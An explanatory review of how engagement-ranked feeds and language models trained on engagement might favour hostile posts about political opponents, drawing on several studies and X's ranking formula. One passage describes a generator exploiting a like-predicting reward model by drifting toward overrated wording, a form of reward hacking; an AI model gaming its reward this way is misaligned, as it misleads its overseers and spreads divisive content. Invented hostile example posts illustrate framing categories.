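# Does optimising for engagement make AI-generated social media content more hostile to the out-group?

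## What is engagement, and how do feeds and language models learn from it?

Engagement is the record of whether people like, share, reply to, click on or linger over a post. Social media companies use that record to decide which posts each user sees. People who post for a living use it to decide what to post next, and some of them now use a language model, a program that produces text, to write their posts.

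In political psychology, a person's in-group is the group they identify with, and an out-group is one they see as opposed to it. In 2021 researchers found that Facebook and Twitter users shared posts about political opponents far more than posts about the author's own side. If posts that express contempt for the out-group get reactions, a system that learns from reactions might learn to favour such posts. Whether it does depends a good deal on the kind of system and how the reactions reach it.

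### How a ranked feed works

The simplest feed is chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now rank posts instead, mostly by predicted engagement. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explains why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A company may want to earn advertising revenue or keep its users long term, but it has no good way to tell how showing one post to one person at one moment affects those goals. It can record a like within seconds, so it uses engagement as a proxy.

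The reaction a company chooses to rank by affects what creators post. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and creators responded with lurid thumbnails. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected viewing time.

The documentation that X (2026) published with the code for its "For You" feed lays out the steps. Software first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from a search of the whole platform for posts that resemble the user's past interests. It throws out duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked or muted accounts. A ranker, the model that decides the order, then estimates how likely this user is to react to each remaining post in each of fifteen ways. The list runs from liking, replying and reposting to pausing on the post, muting its author and reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight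 and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid u,p)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $p$ the post, $a$ a type of reaction, $P(a \mid u,p)$ the predicted probability of that reaction and $w_a$ its weight. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of an author whose posts would otherwise fill the screen, the software sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones. Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" was basically the same, but also adjusted for how close the user was to the poster.

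People at the company choose the weights, and the ranker learns the probabilities from an enormous log of who reacted to what. In effect, it estimates how people like this user responded to posts like this one. If similar users replied to angry posts last month, the predicted chance of a reply to the next angry post goes up, without anyone having to write a rule that favours anger.

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a user's feed has room for one more post. Post A is a photograph of the town library's new reading room. Post B is a complaint that the other party let the library rot. The probabilities below are invented. The last row uses the weights in X's code in August 2026, which *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed from Business Insider: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply.

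| | Post A (reading room) | Post B (complaint) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a repost | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Score if every weight is 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Score with X's August 2026 weights | 0.17 | 0.30 |

With equal weights the photograph wins easily. With X's weights the complaint wins, because its 5 per cent chance of a reply contributes 0.25 by itself. The user is the same in both rows, and so are the posts. (Real probabilities are much lower. On most platforms, Narayanan notes, users engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts. Shrinking every number in the table by the same factor would leave the order alone.)

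The example leaves out the negative weights, which can be very large. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release of the code with an AI model's help, gives the August weight for a tap on "not interested" as −43.2. If that is right, post B loses its lead once the user is just over 0.3 percentage points more likely to dismiss it than to dismiss post A. So a heavy weight on replies alone doesn't guarantee that quarrels rank highest, because people may also dismiss the posts they argue with.

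Weights also go out of date quickly. By Mick's reading, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December. Twitter (now X) adjusted its weights so often that it kept them in a separate file when it first published its formula in 2023, as Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He also warned that doubling a post's score may less than double or more than double the number of people who see it, since each new reaction feeds back into later predictions.

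A more basic problem is that the signal doesn't record why people reacted. Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist quoted in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), observes that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a sign that they want more. The formula above counts a reply that thanks the author the same as a reply that insults the author.

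### How a language model learns to write

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. At each point in a huge body of writing, the model predicts the next word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word), and engineers adjust its internal numbers to give the actual next word a higher probability. After enough training, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including furious political posts, because the training text contained plenty of them. Pretraining favours likely continuations, regardless of whether they make a good post.

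Fine-tuning continues the same training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. These might be helpful answers to questions, or the thousand most-liked posts from a charity's account. The model's output becomes more like the examples, which can include traits they share but weren't chosen for. If half of the most-liked posts are contemptuous of someone, the model will produce contemptuous posts more often.

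Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of examples. Engineers usually show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then writes many drafts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the wording of high-scoring drafts more probable and that of low-scoring drafts less probable. Engineers generally add a penalty to keep the model from changing too much from its original version.

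Instead of using verdicts from paid raters, an engineer could train the reward model to predict likes from a log of posts. The reward model would then do nearly the same job as a ranker. But a ranker can only reorder existing posts, so it can't promote a nasty post about the library unless someone has written one. Training a generator, a language model that writes the posts, can move it toward wording that no person has ever used, including wording whose likes the reward model overestimates.

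Rankers and reward models may also differ in whose reactions count. A ranker predicts each user's reaction separately, while a simple reward model gives a text one score for the whole audience. A text that delights a third of readers and puts off the rest could therefore do very well in a third of feeds and still get a poor reward.

### Four routes from engagement to AI content

A company can train a ranker on engagement, as X does. This AI selects which posts each user sees, but humans may have written every post.

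A company can train a language model on engagement, either by fine-tuning it on popular posts or by using predicted likes as the reward. Both methods change the model itself, so whatever it learns may appear in everything it writes afterwards, for any user.

People or software can keep the AI outputs that did well. Imagine a campaign office that asks an ordinary chatbot for twenty versions of a post, publishes them all, and spends its money on the three that got the most shares. The chatbot has learned nothing, yet the posts that circulate are the ones that engagement picked out. (If the office later fine-tunes a model on its winners, it has trained a generator.)

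Someone can also tell a model to "be engaging". The model then gets no data on users' reactions and writes what its earlier training associates with the word, which may or may not resemble what real users respond to.

Evidence for one of these routes is not evidence for the others. If an audit shows that a ranked feed promotes hostile posts, a generator trained on the same likes might still get more of them with jokes, flattery or made-up statistics, since it can write new posts and isn't limited to ranking existing ones. If a chatbot writes something vicious when told to be engaging, that reflects its stock idea of an engaging post and doesn't show how training on real likes would change it. Similarly, a model that stays polite when told to be engaging could become less polite when trained with an engagement reward.

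On a live platform, engagement can influence AI-generated posts in several ways at once. A trained generator writes a post, a feed ranks it, and the account's owner checks its engagement before writing the next prompt. If hostile AI posts do well there, that alone doesn't show which step introduced the hostility.

### Mention, criticism and hostile framing

The definition of "hostile" also matters. In an imaginary town with two parties, Blue and Gold, a Blue supporter posts about Gold.

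"Gold holds its conference here on Saturday" mentions the out-group. "Gold's budget leaves out the bridge repairs, and the council should vote it down" criticises the out-group by objecting to something the party did. "Gold would happily watch that bridge fall on you" is hostile framing, because it presents the party as bad, threatening or to blame. Unlike the criticism, it can't be answered with facts about the budget.

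A program that searches for the word "Gold" finds all three posts and can't tell them apart. If such posts get extra shares, the extra might come from the hostile ones or from readers' ordinary interest in what their opponents are doing. The difference matters for AI systems because a generator that learned only that naming Gold brings in readers could write a lot about Gold without being hostile.

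*Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman, 2026) describes six forms of hostile framing, called mechanisms in the paper, drawn from theories in psychology and political science. The researchers then looked for all six in 2.86 million posts from TikTok, Truth Social and Twitter/X during the 2024 US presidential election. The examples here are invented.

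| Mechanism | What the wording does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary construction | Sets the group apart from "us" | "Gold voters were never really from this town." |
| Threat construction | Presents the group as a danger to "our" safety, values or future | "One more Gold council and the place you grew up in is gone." |
| Scapegoating | Blames the group for a social problem | "Your rent doubled. Thank a Gold voter." |
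| Negative evaluation | Expresses contempt for the group | "Gold voters are gutless and none too bright." |
| Dehumanization | Denies the group's humanity, individuality or moral standing | "They swarm into every meeting like rats round a bin." |
| Action orientation | Calls for harmful treatment of the group, or makes it seem normal | "Nobody who votes Gold should be allowed to teach." |

A filter that looks for abusive words would catch only a couple of these. The lines about rent and about who is from the town contain no such words, and a language model with a strict rule against insults could write either one. Boundary construction is the mildest of the six and fits least well under hostile framing, because a post can separate "us" from "them" without saying anything bad about "them". But it rarely stays on its own for long. Gerard and colleagues found that boundary construction and threat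 construction were the most tightly linked pair in their data. The odds of finding one were about twenty times as high in posts that contained the other, after accounting for the remaining four. Threat construction and calls for action came next, at about fifteen times. These are associations within posts. Over the life of a story, calls for action tended to appear early and talk of threat later, so the threat often looks like a justification added after the demand.

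The categories overlap. One of the paper's examples of negative evaluation is a line calling migrants criminals, drug dealers and rapists, which would be just as good an example of threat construction. Two trained annotators, working independently, reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The language model that labelled the full collection scored slightly lower, at 0.59, against the humans' settled labels. It caught 93 per cent of the posts that showed a given mechanism, but about 30 per cent of the posts it flagged did not show it. About 44 per cent of the test items were true cases, far more than in an ordinary feed, so the share of false alarms there is probably higher. The links between mechanisms remained when the researchers randomly altered labels to imitate such errors, but raw counts of hostile posts from such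 a labeller are less reliable.

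## How much more engagement do posts about political opponents get?

The best-known figures on posts about political opponents come from counting the names in posts. A short program can do that, whereas judging whether a post is hostile takes a trained annotator or a language model. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) collected 2,730,215 posts from Facebook and Twitter to measure the out-group premium, which is the extra engagement a post gets for referring to the other side, other things being equal. About 830,000 of the posts came from American news outlets and the rest from members of Congress, and most dated from 2016 to 2020.

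### Counting names in 2.7 million posts

The researchers divided the posts into eight datasets by ideology (liberal or conservative), source (media outlet or politician) and platform (Facebook or Twitter). For each party, they compiled a list of its 100 most famous politicians, all its sitting members of Congress, and about ten identity terms, such as "leftist" for Democrats or "right-wing" for Republicans. A Democrat's post with two words from the Republican list scored 2 for out-group language. The researchers used existing lists to count negative words, positive words and "moral-emotional" words, which express both a feeling and a moral judgement (such as "shame").

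For each dataset they fitted a regression, a formula that predicts an outcome from several measurements together:

$$\log(\text{shares}) = b_0 + b_1\,\text{out} + b_2\,\text{in} + b_3\,\text{neg} + b_4\,\text{pos} + b_5\,\text{moral} + \text{controls}$$

The five named terms are the word counts. The controls cover the account's following, whether the post has a link, picture or video, and whether a tweet is itself a retweet. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of shares, the effects multiply. One more out-group word multiplies the expected number of shares by $e^{b_1}$, whether the post would otherwise have had ten shares or ten thousand. Averaging over the eight datasets gave these figures:

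| Kind of word | Change in shares for each extra word |
|---|---|
| Out-group | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| In-group | +5% (not statistically significant) |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

Rathje and colleagues describe these percentages as changes in the odds that someone shares a post. But their formula predicts a number of shares, so the percentages are simpler to read as changes in that number.

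The 95 per cent confidence interval for the out-group figure is +40 to +100 per cent, according to a footnote. The main text gives +43 to +69 per cent, which looks like a misprint, because the estimate of +67 per cent is almost at the top of that range. An interval of this kind should have its estimate in the middle on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a Blue politician's post about the bus timetable would normally get 100 shares. If the politician adds the word "Gold" and the name of Gold's leader, the formula predicts 100 × 1.67², or about 280 shares. If the politician adds two negative words instead, it predicts about 130. The formula can't hold for posts with many out-group words. Ten would multiply shares by almost 170, which is unrealistic for a post that simply lists ten Gold councillors.

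The premium averaged 41 per cent per out-group word for news outlets and 99 per cent for members of Congress. On Twitter, each out-group word multiplied retweets by 2.80 for Republican members of Congress but by only 1.29 for conservative outlets. Rathje and colleagues suggest that politicians gain more because they have a party label and a large partisan following.

In-group words had less consistent effects. On Twitter, each one went with about 25 per cent fewer retweets for Democrats in Congress and 15 per cent fewer for Republicans. But for conservative outlets on Facebook, an in-group word went with slightly more extra shares than an out-group word, 37 per cent against 35 (although out-group words still explained more of the variation in shares). The familiar summary, that posts about opponents spread about twice as well as posts about one's own side, therefore depends heavily on politicians'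 posts. It comes from a separate comparison, in which posts that named only the out-group got 2.32 times as many shares as posts that named only the in-group. The paper's interval for that figure, 1.57 to 2.47, has the same fault as the earlier one, so 2.32 is best treated as a rough estimate.

### What a word count leaves open

Rathje and colleagues inferred the "animosity" in their paper's title from Facebook reactions, because their word lists detect only mentions of a group. Each out-group word multiplied "angry" reactions by 2.19, and "haha" reactions by 2.92 for liberal outlets and 2.47 for conservative ones. Each in-group word multiplied "love" reactions by 1.57. Readers evidently got angry at posts about the out-group or laughed at someone in them.

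This is decent evidence about what readers share, but weaker evidence about how wording affects sharing. One of the most popular posts from a liberal outlet, with 82,886 shares, was "BREAKING: PRESIDENT TRUMP HAS BEEN IMPEACHED", which insults and blames nobody. A popular conservative tweet invited every American to watch "Joe Biden's latest brain freeze", which is plainly contemptuous. The program scored both as out-group language, so the 67 per cent figure doesn't show whether naming the other side or mocking it led to the extra shares.

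The design is also correlational. Posts about the other side may cover bigger events, and for most of this period a Democrat's other side included the president. Rathje and colleagues partly dealt with this by running each word list separately. Each identity term, a list that includes no politicians' names, was associated with 91 per cent more engagement. The figure was 82 per cent for famous politicians and 43 per cent for the full list of members of Congress. So Trump's name can't account for the whole effect. But a post about "Republicans" may also report a vote that everyone was discussing that day, and the controls don't measure how important the news was.

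The researchers also didn't know who shared each post or how many people saw it. Both platforms ranked their feeds, so the final counts reflect both readers' preferences and which posts the ranking algorithm showed them. Separating the two effects requires an audit that compares a ranked feed with an unranked one.

### Randomised headlines

News sites sometimes write several headlines for one story and show each to a random share of visitors. Because the story is the same and the groups of visitors are similar, a difference in clicks must come from the headline. Upworthy, an American site known for viral stories, kept the results of its tests, which are now available to researchers as the Upworthy Research Archive.

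Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analysed 43,932 of these headlines, which the site had shown about 164 million times. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3 per cent, language about group identities alone raised it by 5.9 per cent, and the two together raised it by 9.9 per cent. The effects are additive in that the combined increase is close to the sum of the separate ones (10.2 per cent), with no extra increase from using both.

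Negativity about out-groups raised clicks by 14.1 per cent, while negativity about in-groups raised them by only 1.6 per cent. If people clicked on anything unpleasant, or on anything about a group, the two increases would be much closer. The difference gives some causal support to the idea that hostility toward an out-group attracts attention.

Still, Upworthy's editors wrote the headlines, and two headlines for the same story usually differ in more than one way. The more hostile version may also have been shorter or given away less of the story. Randomisation makes the readers comparable, but it doesn't separate the effect of hostility from the effects of these other differences.

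Clicking is also private, while sharing is public. Rathje and Van Bavel's 2025 review, *The Psychology of Virality*, cites evidence that people are more willing to share positive material than to view it, perhaps because they want to look good. Posts about political opponents could therefore have a smaller advantage in shares than in clicks, or a larger one if the sharer's friends are partisans too.

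The 14.1 per cent figure is far below the 67 per cent per word in the 2021 study. The two figures measure different behaviour, so the gap is hard to interpret. One likely reason for it is that the headline tests compare headlines for the same story, whereas some of the extra engagement with ordinary posts probably comes from their subject matter.

Upworthy's readers may not be typical either. The data also record behaviour from 2013 to 2015, as Digital Content Next, a trade association for online publishers, pointed out about earlier work on the archive. A much larger set of tests has since complicated the finding about negativity. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a 2026 preprint covering more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news sites, negative language made no difference to engagement on average. It raised engagement on some sites and lowered it on others, and neither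 the content nor the structure of the sites explained the pattern.

A preprint reporting five experiments with 8,369 people suggested that the effect of negative language on engagement depends on readers' goals. People looking for credible information took negative language as a sign that someone was trying to manipulate them, and engaged less. People looking for enjoyment sometimes found the same language more appealing. The preprint covers negativity in general, so it doesn't overturn the finding about out-groups, but it does make it risky to apply a percentage from one site's readers to another's.

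### Solidarity after a crisis

Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues (2024), in *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, repeated the 2021 word count for Ukraine, using about 812,000 posts by pro-Ukrainian and pro-Russian news outlets from the seven months before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. They deliberately kept their word lists neutral, using the names of the two countries, their capitals, currencies and largest cities, the Kremlin and its Ukrainian counterpart, and ten well-known politicians on each side. Each out-group word was associated with 4 to 23 per cent more engagement, and each in-group word with 4 to 16 per cent more. The increase was larger for out-group words in three of the four datasets and equal in the fourth, pro-Russian Twitter. The out-group association therefore also appeared in a very different conflict, though it was much smaller than in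 the United States.

The team also labelled the attitude of each pro-Ukrainian post, which the American study had not done. They trained one classifier to detect solidarity with Ukrainians and another to detect hostility toward Russians. A post thanking a turtle for "taking such a clear position" after it bit a Russian woman in Turkey counted as hostile. Even before the invasion, posts expressing solidarity got more engagement than hostile ones, although posts mentioning Russia got more than posts mentioning Ukraine in the same months. Higher engagement for mentioning the out-group therefore doesn't mean that hostility gets the most engagement.

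After the invasion the gap widened. Solidarity posts by news outlets got 92 per cent more engagement on Facebook and 68 per cent more on Twitter, while hostile posts got 1 per cent more on Facebook, with no detectable difference on Twitter. The extra engagement for each word naming Russia also fell, from 16 to 7 per cent on Facebook and from 23 to 6 per cent on Twitter.

Solidarity posts probably didn't get more engagement than hostile ones just because readers had tired of hostility. Hostile posts rose from about 10 to 35 per cent of the outlets' Facebook output, but solidarity posts also doubled, from 15 to 31 per cent, and kept their lead in engagement. Kyrychenko and colleagues consider it possible that the platforms demoted hostile posts, but Facebook and Twitter would both have needed to do so to a similar extent. In a separate sample of about 149,000 tweets sent from Ukraine, which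 was not limited to news outlets, the gap was smaller: solidarity posts got 14 per cent more engagement and hostile posts 7 per cent more. This part of the work was exploratory, because the researchers built their classifiers after they had collected the data and seen what was popular.

Two of them then joined a team that tested the idea on American politics, with a plan registered in advance. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, gathered 62,118 Facebook posts by 484 partisan politicians, commentators and news outlets from July 2024, when a gunman wounded Donald Trump and, eight days later, Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign. The language model GPT-4o labelled each post for hostility and solidarity, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human coders. The regressions included separate terms for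 naming either party, so the hostility figures below exclude the effect of merely mentioning the other side.

| Period in July 2024 | Republican side: hostility | Republican side: solidarity | Democratic side: hostility | Democratic side: solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–12, before both events | +43% | +36% | +47% | +20% |
| 13–20, after the shooting | +20% | +53% | +55% | +3% (not significant) |
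| 21–29, after Biden's withdrawal | +51% | +26% | +79% | +91% |

The first row is probably the best available estimate of how much engagement hostile framing itself adds in ordinary American conditions. The effect is substantial for both parties and, at least for Republicans, much closer to the effect of expressing solidarity than the 2021 word counts would suggest. Posts that are warm toward the in-group and posts that are hostile toward the out-group both tend to get more engagement, but a count of party names would miss many of the warm ones because they say "we" instead.

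In the other two rows, solidarity overtakes hostility for whichever party has just had the shock, but hostile posts do not always lose engagement. Marks and colleagues write in their introduction that they did in both crises, but their results fit that only for Republicans, whose hostility premium fell from 43 to 20 per cent, and that fall was not statistically significant. Among Democrats, the premium reached its highest value, 79 per cent, in the same week that solidarity overtook it. In Ukraine, by contrast, hostility brought outlets almost no extra engagement. An invasion and a change of candidate are hardly comparable, and "crisis" may be too broad a category to predict much.

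Among Republicans, the order of hostility and solidarity by engagement also reversed twice in under four weeks. A system trained on one week of Facebook reactions could therefore favour the wrong kind of post the next week.

### Countries with more than two sides

The United States has two large parties whose supporters dislike each other. Researchers measure this as affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. In a country with several parties, the out-group is less obvious, because it could be the opposing bloc or a party with similar politics that competes for the same voters.

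*Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) defines the in-group both as the politician's party and as its bloc. Tweets attacking an out-group received on average 3.18 more likes under the party definition and 3.77 more under the bloc definition. These are numbers of likes, so they can't be compared directly with the American percentages, but the direction is the same. Negative tweets were considerably more common when the researchers counted every other party as an out-group, which suggests that much of Swedish politicians' hostility is aimed at parties in their own bloc.

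In Taiwan's 2024 presidential race, the effect of mentioning opponents varied by candidate. *Identity Collapse?* (2023), a study of posts from the run-up to the election, found that engagement rose with mentions of the out-group for the three challengers, Hou, Ko and Gou. Ko's posts also got slightly less engagement as he mentioned his own side more. For Lai, the vice-president and governing party's candidate, mentioning the out-group made no difference. Perhaps voters who want a change reward attacks on those in power, while a governing party's supporters are less interested in attacks, but four candidates are far too few to settle this.

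The opposite seems to hold in Spain. Martin-Gutierrez, Robles Morales and colleagues (2024), in *In-party love spreads more efficiently than out-party hate in online communities*, collected about 41 million tweets from four election campaigns between 2015 and 2019. They placed users on a left–right scale according to whom they retweeted, and measured each user's efficiency as retweets received per tweet written. Then they read samples of tweets from groups of users who stood out. The efficient groups mostly praised their own parties. Groups that attacked other parties a lot appeared as the radical-right party Vox rose, and they got few retweets.

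One large exception was an efficient right-wing group that posted mainly attacks on the Socialists during the April 2019 campaign, though it had gone back to praise by November. The method is also weaker than the title suggests, because it compares users rather than posts. The efficiency score doesn't adjust for follower counts, so a party's official account, which has many followers and routinely praises the party, would look efficient regardless of how people felt about hostility. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues note that the radical groups' low scores might reflect the parties they supported rather than their attacks on others.

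*Patterns of partisan toxicity and engagement* (Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest comparison, covering nine countries: the United States, Canada, Turkey and six in Europe (Britain, Spain, France, Italy, Germany and Poland). The study started from all 375 million public tweets posted worldwide over 24 hours in September 2022, and used retweets of politicians to divide politically active users in each country into two camps. Interactions between the camps were more toxic and received less engagement than interactions within a camp. In the preprint version, *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023), the difference in engagement was statistically significant in every country except Canada. Highly toxic posts also got less engagement than mild ones in all nine countries, although the German result was not significant.

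The apparent contradiction with the American word counts probably comes from the kind of post studied. It can't come from national character, because the United States is one of the nine countries. Falkenberg and colleagues looked at posts that mention a particular user in the other camp, as when a Blue supporter tags a Gold councillor to complain about the bridge. That supporter is talking to Gold, whereas a Blue politician who tells Blue followers that Gold let the bridge rot is talking about Gold to people who agree. There is no reason to expect both kinds of post to get the same engagement.

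The measure of hostility differs as well. "Toxic" in this research means rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion, so a toxicity score could easily miss the line that blames Gold voters for the rent. People may dislike swearing and still share a polite accusation. Democracy Reporting International's *From Engagement to Enmity* classed only 140 posts about the 2024 European Parliament election as toxic, or 0.46 per cent. These often drew more engagement than other posts, so rudeness is not always unpopular.

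### Whose reactions are they?

Rathje and Van Bavel's review reports that negativity and toxicity spread better for public figures than for ordinary users. It also suggests that the people who spread such posts are unusual. In Heltzel and Laurin's study of cross-party tweets, most people disapproved of divisive posts, but the small minority who often interact with politicians on Twitter approved of them. When other researchers asked people online what they would prefer to share, most chose something good about their own party over something bad about the other one.

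Another study in the review found that politicians' hostile tweets got more likes than civil ones, but fewer likes per retweet. Outside judges who read the tweets tended to disapprove of those with a low ratio of likes to retweets. A hostile post may therefore get many likes because many people saw it, even if only a modest share of them enjoyed it. A model trained on raw totals would learn mostly from the people who enjoyed it.

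Audiences on the left and right may differ too, although the evidence conflicts. Rathje and colleagues found no reliable difference between liberal and conservative authors in 2021. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (PNAS Nexus, 2025) examines how toxic congressional tweets were and who retweeted them. Toxic tweets by Democrats about Republicans were the most likely to spread, while Republicans' tweets about Democrats spread much less. As a Democrat's tweet got more toxic, liberals retweeted it more and conservatives retweeted it less. In the 2021 data, by contrast, Republicans on Twitter gained the most from each out-group word. The difference between naming an opponent and being rude may be enough to explain the mismatch.

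Politicians appear to notice which posts get engagement. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025), a working paper on messages by members of Congress across several platforms, shows that their rhetoric grew more negative and more partisan over the social media years. Negative, partisan and position-taking posts got more positive engagement than other posts, in some cases over twice the expected number of shares or retweets. That alone doesn't prove that engagement changed how politicians post. Rathje and Van Bavel cite more direct evidence from a study of incivility on Twitter since 2009, in which politicians became more uncivil after incivility had brought them likes and retweets. The same politicians did not become more uncivil in their debates and speeches in Congress.

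Even so, several studies in the review found that politicians post more about their own side than about the other, although attacks on the other side spread better. Politicians have donors, colleagues and voters to think about, and some may not like writing attacks.

Posts about political opponents gain the most engagement when a well-known partisan writes them for sympathetic followers in a country with two entrenched camps. Members of Congress on Twitter between 2016 and 2020 fit that description, and one more word about the out-group more than doubled their retweets. The gain is smaller for news outlets, and smaller still when only the headline of a story changes. In pre-war Ukraine, each such word added less than 25%, and in Taiwan, one candidate's posts gained nothing from mentioning opponents. Posts about the in-group get more engagement than posts about the out-group when politically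 active users address opponents directly, and often for a while after a group has been attacked or has lost its leader.

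## Do feeds ranked by engagement amplify hostility toward the other side?

A ranker decides how many people see a post, so it can make readers' taste for hostility look much stronger than it is. Suppose a Blue politician publishes one post about the bus timetable and another that sneers at Gold. In a chronological feed, 1,000 followers see both, and 50 like the first while 65 like the second. A ranker that has learned this pattern might show the second post to 2,000 people, and it would then get about 130 likes. Someone who compared 130 likes with 50 would conclude that sneering brings in 160 per cent more, although readers' preference accounts for only 30 per cent. Rathje and colleagues wrote that they couldn't tell from their 2021 counts how far the platforms' algorithms had amplified out-group animosity. An audit can measure this amplification by comparing the posts the ranker picks with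 those that the same user, or a similar one, would see in a chronological feed.

### Twitter's ranked feed in 2023

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each user installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and covered the screen so that the user couldn't read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The user then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. Some people took part more than once, which brought the total to 1,730 pairs of feeds. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, supplement to the study's preprint).

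Users who marked a tweet as political and left-leaning then said whether its author was expressing anger, frustration or hostility toward a person or group on the right. For right-leaning tweets, they answered the same question about the left. "Out-group" here means the tweet author's opponents, who may be the reader's own side. For a left-leaning reader, a tweet from the left attacking the right counts as out-group animosity, and so does a tweet from the right attacking the left.

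The table gives the average difference between the ranked and the chronological feed in standard deviations, which measure how much users' chronological feeds differ from one another. If the scores followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 would move an average feed past about 9 per cent of the others.

| What users judged | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
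| Author's hostility toward the author's out-group | +0.24 | – |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's feelings toward the reader's out-group | −0.17 | – |
| Reader's feelings toward the reader's in-group | +0.08 | – |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The researchers also asked GPT-4, a language model, the questions about the tweets themselves, and its answers showed differences in the same direction.

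Milli and colleagues counted every non-political tweet as having no animosity, so a feed could score higher on hostility simply by containing more politics. In the anger comparison for political tweets alone, which avoids this problem, the ranked tweets were much angrier than the chronological ones. The ranker must have been selecting angrier political tweets, whether or not it also showed more politics.

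Users didn't particularly want those tweets. They rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall than the chronological feed, but rated its political tweets lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So, at least on politics, the posts that kept people on Twitter were at odds with what they said they wanted to see.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on those stated preferences. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a user had judged, giving it 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want such tweets. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, which contained less anger, partisanship and out-group animosity than Twitter's feed.

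But almost all of the drop in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. In the imaginary town, a Blue reader would see fewer tweets by Gold supporters and about as many tweets attacking Gold as before. The researchers found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how the tweets made people feel about either side. People who choose their own tweets seem to filter out insults aimed at their own side but keep those aimed at their opponents.

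Tweets could get only three possible scores, so many tied, and the first simulation broke ties at random. In another version, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing users' exposure to their own side. Many users must have had civil tweets available that they wanted just as much as the hostile ones. Both simulations were exploratory and drew on only twenty tweets per person, about half of which Twitter's ranker had picked. A real platform could search far more posts and might find more civil ones from the other side.

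The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Fifty-three per cent were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 per cent in a national survey, and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 43 per cent. Ranking also affects the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. If those accounts are more hostile than the ones users would have found on their own, the audit understates how much hostility ranking adds.

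### Three feeds on Bluesky

An audit like this one depends on how the company's ranker works at the time. Bluesky, a platform that resembles Twitter, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, and Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) used this to test their own rankers in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who were active on Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Of these, 1,834 logged in at least once and 1,475 completed the study. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the feeds.

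One feed was chronological. For the engagement feed, the researchers gathered the posts that had received the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, then chose those most similar to posts the user had engaged with before. The third feed, called "diversified extremity", also started by predicting what the user would engage with, but gave less prominence to toxic political posts and to people who post constantly.

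Brady and colleagues expected the engagement feed to amplify posts that are intergroup (about social groups), moralized or emotional, because people pay most attention to them, and it did. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), moral outrage and political content increased most, by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3 per cent for political posts alone after the election, so the 80 per cent presumably refers to outrage. Toxic posts also increased.

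These categories differ from hostility toward an out-group. One of the researchers' examples of an intergroup post calls Donald Trump a "cult leader" whose voters lack sophistication. Another says, without insulting anyone, that undocumented residents pay more in health-care taxes than their care costs. The researchers' first program for finding intergroup posts agreed with human coders only 62 per cent of the time, on samples where guessing would have scored about 50. When they replaced it with a language model that scored 80 per cent, the measured amplification was larger. But like the 2021 word counts, the result for intergroup posts still doesn't separate hostile posts from others. Outrage and toxicity are closer to hostility, but neither label identifies the target. The Twitter audit provides more direct evidence about hostility toward political opponents.

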